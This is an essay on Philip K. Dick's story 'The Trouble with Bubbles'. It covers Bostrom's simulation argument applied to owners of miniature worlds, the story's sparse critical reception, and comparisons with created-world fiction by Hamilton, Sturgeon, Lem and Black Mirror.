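Bostrom suggests that people who may themselves be simulated have a selfish reason to be good. Applied to the makers and owners of worlds, the argument goes like this:

1. People who control a world can't be sure that nobody controls theirs.
2. If somebody does, she may be watching, and she may reward or punish them according to how they behave.
3. So they have a selfish reason to treat the beings in their own world well.
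4. Whoever controls their world is in the same doubt about hers, and so has the same reason. Even people in an uncreated world have it, because they can't know that they are in one.
5. People at every level can therefore expect those above them to have a reason to behave well, and this strengthens their own.

Bostrom calls this a "truly virtuous circle" and thinks it might produce "a kind of universal ethical imperative", but he presents the idea as speculation, among some loose comparisons with religion.

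An argument of this kind might have worked better than Hull's speech, because the owners could accept it without caring about anyone but themselves. Keeping her bubble whole would also require very little of Becker, so even a small chance of punishment could make it sensible.

The possibility of owners above gives an owner a reason for mercy only if they are more likely to reward mercy than cruelty. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, has a similar problem, since some other god might punish the believer. Suppose Becker sees a 1 percent chance that an owner above would punish her for smashing her city, and an equal chance that one would enjoy the sight and reward her. If the punishment and reward would be equally large, they cancel out, even if she is certain that she has an owner.

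The only owners Dick shows give her little help in estimating those chances. They judge a world by how far it has evolved, ignore how its people treat anyone, and smash the winning world. If Hull's owner is like them, kindness won't protect his world, and progress may endanger it. Bostrom mentions a comparable danger for simulations. Simulators might shut down a civilization just before it became posthuman, because running it after that might take a great deal of computing power. Becker has no such reason, but she destroys her world at about the same stage.

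An owner would also find it hard to reward the right people. Bostrom's simulators could follow the beliefs in every human brain, and he considers an afterlife a real possibility for simulated people. The owner of a bubble looks in through a magnifier and can intervene with tidal waves and volcanoes. Without backups, she can't bring anyone back. She could wipe out a coast to punish one cruel person, but she has no obvious way to spare that person's neighbors.

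The earthquake makes a poor punishment in almost every way. It comes just after people have lost interest in bubbles, so anyone who took it as a verdict on their behavior might conclude that the owner wanted them to keep smashing. The difference in speed could explain the delay, since ten years of smashing might last only five or six seconds for an owner, but it wouldn't explain the choice of victims. The earthquake kills people who happen to be on a particular road. Some of them had probably smashed bubbles and others had not, and Becker, as far as anyone knows, is at home rather than on the road.

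Utopia or Dystopia similarly argues that if we live in a simulation, earthquakes and pandemics suggest that the simulator doesn't care about the suffering of individuals. The essay recalls Pierre Bayle's answer to those who excused God by appealing to human free will. Bayle compared such a creator to a parent who gives children freedom while knowing that it will kill them. Free will also doesn't explain earthquakes. Bostrom could reply that any reward might come after death, where nobody can see it. But he writes in the same paper that our best guide to how our creators have set up our world is ordinary study of the world, and such study gives no sign of a reward for mercy.

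Another version of the argument needs no reward. If the people above think much as Becker does, her decision to spare her city is some evidence that they will spare the world she lives in. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives her a reason to spare the city, because her choice doesn't cause theirs. The argument would also lose its force if the people above were less like her than she supposed.

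### Imagining having an owner

The same thought has a much simpler moral use. An owner asks how she would want to be treated if she lived in a bubble, and treats the people in hers that way. This is the Golden Rule, and it doesn't depend on how many worlds there are. Even if Becker were certain that nobody owned her world, she could imagine herself on one of the bridges in her city and see what is wrong with smashing it.

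The moral and selfish arguments can support opposite choices. If scientists proved that Hull's world had no owner, the selfish reason for sparing bubbles would disappear, but the moral one would remain. If they proved that it had an owner who enjoyed watching worlds break, people would have a selfish reason to hold the Contest Parties.

The 1,001 worlds can also support the moral argument. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules are the ones people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. If someone had to choose a rule about smashing and knew only that she lived in one of the 1,001 worlds, she would forbid it, since in 1,000 of them her life depends on an owner. Her motive is self-interest, though her ignorance makes the choice impartial. Once she is back with the bubble she owns, keeping the rule doesn't protect her, because whoever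 might own her world never agreed to it, so she will keep it only if she cares about being fair.

Hull, who may now be one of the inhabitants himself, is an odd person to have this thought, because he was already on their side. Dick gives no sign that it has occurred to Becker or to anyone else who has smashed a world.

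## How has the story been read and cited?

Few people have written about "The Trouble with Bubbles", and those who have often focus on Hull's fear at the end. Reviewers of Dick's *Collected Stories* give it a sentence or a paragraph, and fan guides summarize it. No scholar seems to have written an article about it, and no philosopher seems to have cited it.

### Reviews and reader guides

A short Publishers Weekly review of the 2011 edition of *The Collected Stories of Philip K. Dick, Vol. Two* counts the story among the book's "more obscure works" but calls those works noteworthy. T. S. Miller, who reviewed the same edition for the magazine Strange Horizons, thinks it a fine story with a fairly predictable twist. Miller quotes the breakfast conversation to illustrate a bad habit of 1950s science fiction, in which characters explain their own world to each other for the reader's benefit.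 The criticism is fair, since Hull and Longstreet tell each other about failed expeditions that everyone in their society must have heard of.

Miller also says that Dick anticipated the computer game *SimCity* (1989), and that half the game's appeal is calling down disasters on a miniature city. Hull's list and the game both include fires, tornadoes and earthquakes. But the citizens of *SimCity* are little more than statistics, so a player can destroy the city without hurting anyone.

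*All 27 stories from PKD's 'Collected Stories, Vol. 2' (1987), ranked*, a post on the blog Reviews from My Couch, puts "The Trouble with Bubbles" ninth, ahead of the much better-known "Second Variety". "Project: Earth", the other story about raising tiny people, comes 24th because the reviewer finds it less tight. The earthquake prompts the reviewer to imagine a god making a "similarly pointless display of power with us". "Pointless" fits the smashing of the bubbles, but an owner who sent an earthquake to make a civilization develop would have a purpose, even if a cruel one.

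Fan guides tend to describe the story as being about man playing God, in a universe where physical size is relative. The World Dick Made's *Simulated Reality* page lists it beside *Ubik*, *Eye in the Sky* and "I Hope I Shall Arrive Soon", in which a ship's computer feeds false worlds to a passenger whose body is frozen. "Simulated reality" suits those works better, because the passenger is wrong about where he is, while the people in Lora Becker's city walk on real bridges and only don't know about their owner.

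Other readers also describe the bubbles as if they were software. Miller writes of "pet virtual worlds that maybe aren't so virtual", and Telltale Books describes a game that people become addicted to. These descriptions make Hull's claim that the civilizations are real sound more daring than it is, since anyone at the party could check it with the magnifier.

### Was it Dick's first story of this kind?

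Telltale Books makes the biggest claim for the story. It says this is the first story in which Dick "really digs into" the idea that beings from other universes manipulate us, and is therefore very important in his career. The dates of his other early stories only partly support this.

Hidden beings appear in Dick's fiction from the beginning. In "Roog", which he sold in 1951, a dog barks at garbagemen who may be aliens and may one day eat the family. Barlow points out in *Reality, Religion, and Politics in the Fiction of Philip K. Dick* that Dick never lets the reader know whether the dog is right. The Roogs may be raiding our world, but they don't run it, so the story is at most a forerunner.

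"Project: Earth" is a more serious rival. In it, humans are somebody's experiment, since the old man's two earlier failures are recognizably the angels and the human race. The story reached Dick's agents a week before "The Trouble with Bubbles", so he probably finished it first, but it was published three months later, in December 1953.

The clearest early example is "Adjustment Team", published in 1954. Its hero discovers officials altering his office and coworkers on the orders of a controller called the Old Man. He meets the people responsible, whereas Hull has only a suspicion. Reviews from My Couch dates the writing to 1953, and Dick's agents had "The Trouble with Bubbles" by mid-January that year, so "Adjustment Team" is almost certainly the later story. Dick also wrote the novel *The Cosmic Puppets* in 1953, though it was not published until 1956. In it, a man returns to his home town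 and finds it overlaid with illusion and fought over by two godlike powers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes this as an early, crude form of the fear of godlike manipulation that Dick kept returning to.

"The Trouble with Bubbles" is one of several stories from about the same year in which Dick tried out the idea, and possibly the first to be published. The phrase "digs into" overstates the story's treatment of the idea, which comes up only in the last few lines.

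The idea was not new to science fiction either. The Encyclopedia's entry on *Gods and Demons* connects it with Charles Fort, an American collector of strange reports, who liked to suggest that humans are property. The entry also lists Eric Frank Russell's "Hobbyist" (1947), about a god who created the life in the Galaxy for aesthetic pleasure. A regular reader of the magazines in 1953 might have guessed Dick's ending, as Miller did.

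### Scholars and philosophers

Academic critics have mostly studied Dick's novels. Darko Suvin (1975), in *Philip K. Dick's Opus*, calls the stories "clearly secondary to his novels", because the novels develop the themes of the best stories more fully and give Dick room to set his characters against each other. Suvin probably did not have "The Trouble with Bubbles" much in mind, since it had been out of print for twenty years. His judgment better fits the half of the story about people who suspect that somebody else controls their world, a subject Dick returned to at length and with more skill. The novels deal much less with the other half, which is about whether such control should be legal.

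Barlow's dissertation discusses this kind of power in the chapter *Controlling Worlds And Fictions*, which opens with another Dick story, "Small Town". Verne Haskel has built a model of his town in his basement. He tears out the building where he works, remakes the rest to suit himself, and disappears into the model. His wife and her lover then find that the real town has changed to match, with Haskel as mayor and the police coming for them. Barlow uses the story to ask what any creator, whether a god, a writer or a political visionary, owes to the world he makes. Barlow counts at least ten earlier Dick stories about control, and "The Trouble with Bubbles" is presumably among them. It fits the question of what a creator owes better than "Small Town" does, because a bubble may have a city in it, while Haskel's model is empty when he works on it.

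Philosophers have also used Dick's fiction to think about moral status. In *Disentangling Human Nature from Moral Status*, Okapal (2023) discusses two novels about androids, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* and *We Can Build You*, and argues that the word "human" conflates the question of what a being is with questions about how to treat it. Following the philosopher Benjamin Hale, Okapal separates three questions: what potentially relevant features a being has, whether those features bring it into our moral deliberations at all, and how much weight it then gets. "The Trouble with Bubbles" would make a good test of this distinction. Characters in the android novels argue over what the androids are, whereas Becker's guests can see what the beings in her bubble are and it makes no difference to how they treat them.

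The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has four theme entries where the story would be an obvious example, but each cites other works by Dick instead. *Gods and Demons* discusses several of his novels, and *Great and Small* mentions "Prominent Author". *Toys in SF* cites "War Game", in which a toy citadel distracts inspectors from a more dangerous board game. *Pocket Universe* cites the novel *Time Out of Joint*, about a man living in an artificial town. That entry also has a category for stories in which humans manipulate artificial life, and its examples are Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" and Greg Egan's "Crystal Nights" (2008).

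Neither the philosophical literature on simulated beings nor AI safety researchers' online discussions of mind crime appear to cite "The Trouble with Bubbles." A passing mention may exist, but there is no sign that the story influenced either debate. The long gap in publication can't be the whole reason, because the story has been available in book form since 1987, well before Bostrom's work on simulations. Philosophers who wanted a story about created minds already had one by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem that makes the case in more detail.

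### Other stories of created worlds

Edmond Hamilton's "Fessenden's Worlds" (1937) comes closest to Dick's plot. Fessenden, a scientist, makes a miniature universe in his laboratory, with suns, planets and physical living peoples. He sends disasters to their worlds to see how they will respond. The narrator watches and is appalled, and his reaction is most of what persuades the reader that these people matter. Afterward he wonders whether our own universe belongs to some larger Fessenden, and the same thought seems to frighten Hull in Dick's story sixteen years later. Hamilton assumes that a decent person who sees the victims will want to save them, whereas in Dick's story a whole roomful of people can see them and start stamping on their worlds anyway.

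In Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), a biochemist named Kidder breeds a race of tiny, fast-living creatures called Neoterics. They are biological, like the inhabitants of a bubble. Kidder threatens them with one danger after another so that they will invent a way out, then uses their inventions, much as someone might feed a world problems to get solutions. Sturgeon shows that the Neoterics matter by making them cleverer than Kidder, and eventually dangerous. By the end they live behind a shield that nobody outside can break, and the narrator fears the day they come out.

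Dick's owners, by contrast, want only a prize from their worlds. At the average speed of Becker's world, one more minute would have advanced her city by about a century. Nobody at the party considers that the city might well have worked out how to reach the stars in that time, which Becker's own society had longed to do for generations.

Stanisław Lem's *The Seventh Sally or How Trurl's Own Perfection Led to No Good* (1965) provides the argument that Hull doesn't get to finish. Trurl, a brilliant constructor, builds a deposed tyrant a kingdom in a box about three feet long, with subjects to oppress. He is pleased with himself until his friend Klapaucius calls it a terrible crime. Trurl says the kingdom is only a model, and Klapaucius asks whether our civilization would be a model too if there were others a hundred million times larger. Trurl says the kingdom's births and battles are just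 electrons moving about as he arranged them. Klapaucius gets him to admit that the processes organize themselves, and replies that the same description fits the two of them. When Trurl says no one can know whether the subjects feel anything, Klapaucius answers that "a sufferer is one who behaves like a sufferer" and challenges him to prove otherwise.

This is too simple as a general rule, since an actor can behave like a sufferer without being in pain. Klapaucius's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Trurl admits that he built the box so that nobody could ever show the subjects to be puppets, because the king would have lost interest in ruling them if he knew they were. Since Trurl made sure the doubt could not be removed, he can't fairly use it in his own defense.

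Lem also goes further into what should happen next. Trurl starts to say that he will destroy the kingdom, and chokes on the word. He then suggests an election, but Klapaucius points out that he made all the subjects either feudal lords or vassals. Trurl asks where changing their institutions ends and tampering with their minds begins, and Klapaucius has no answer. Hull faces none of these problems when he imagines the State sealing off the bubbles. In the end, the subjects free themselves by breaking out of the box, then cover the asteroid with cities and put the king into orbit as their moon. They can leave the machine and sail boats on real puddles, which counts against reading the kingdom as a computer simulation, as people sometimes do, though Trurl does call it a simulator.

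Lem's story has been more influential than Dick's. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted it in *The Mind's I* (1981), a widely read anthology on minds and selves, and Will Wright, the designer of *SimCity*, has named it as an inspiration for the game.

In the *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything" (2025), the inhabitants really are software. A game programmer creates small digital creatures called Thronglets, and a young reviewer becomes convinced, partly through taking LSD, that he can understand them. When an acquaintance tortures and kills some of them for fun, the reviewer kills him. For much of the episode, the viewer has only the reviewer's word that the Thronglets have minds. Dick's story raises no such doubt about Becker's citizens. Dick's manuscript was also called "Plaything", but that is an obvious title for such a story, and nothing suggests that the episode's makers knew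 of it.

In all four stories, one exceptional person makes the world, and the moral question is mostly what he or whoever he gives it to does with it. Dick turns the created world into a consumer product, so stopping one customer would save only one world. Klapaucius only has to convince Trurl, who is ashamed by the end of their conversation and sets off to put things right. Hull, however, needs a majority in the Directorate, which votes down his proposed ban.

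Hull also cannot appeal to the members' fear. Sturgeon's Neoterics, Lem's subjects and the Thronglets all become powerful enough that their makers would have been wise to treat them well. The people in the bubbles never become that powerful, and the members who vote against Hull have no reason to think they are risking anything.
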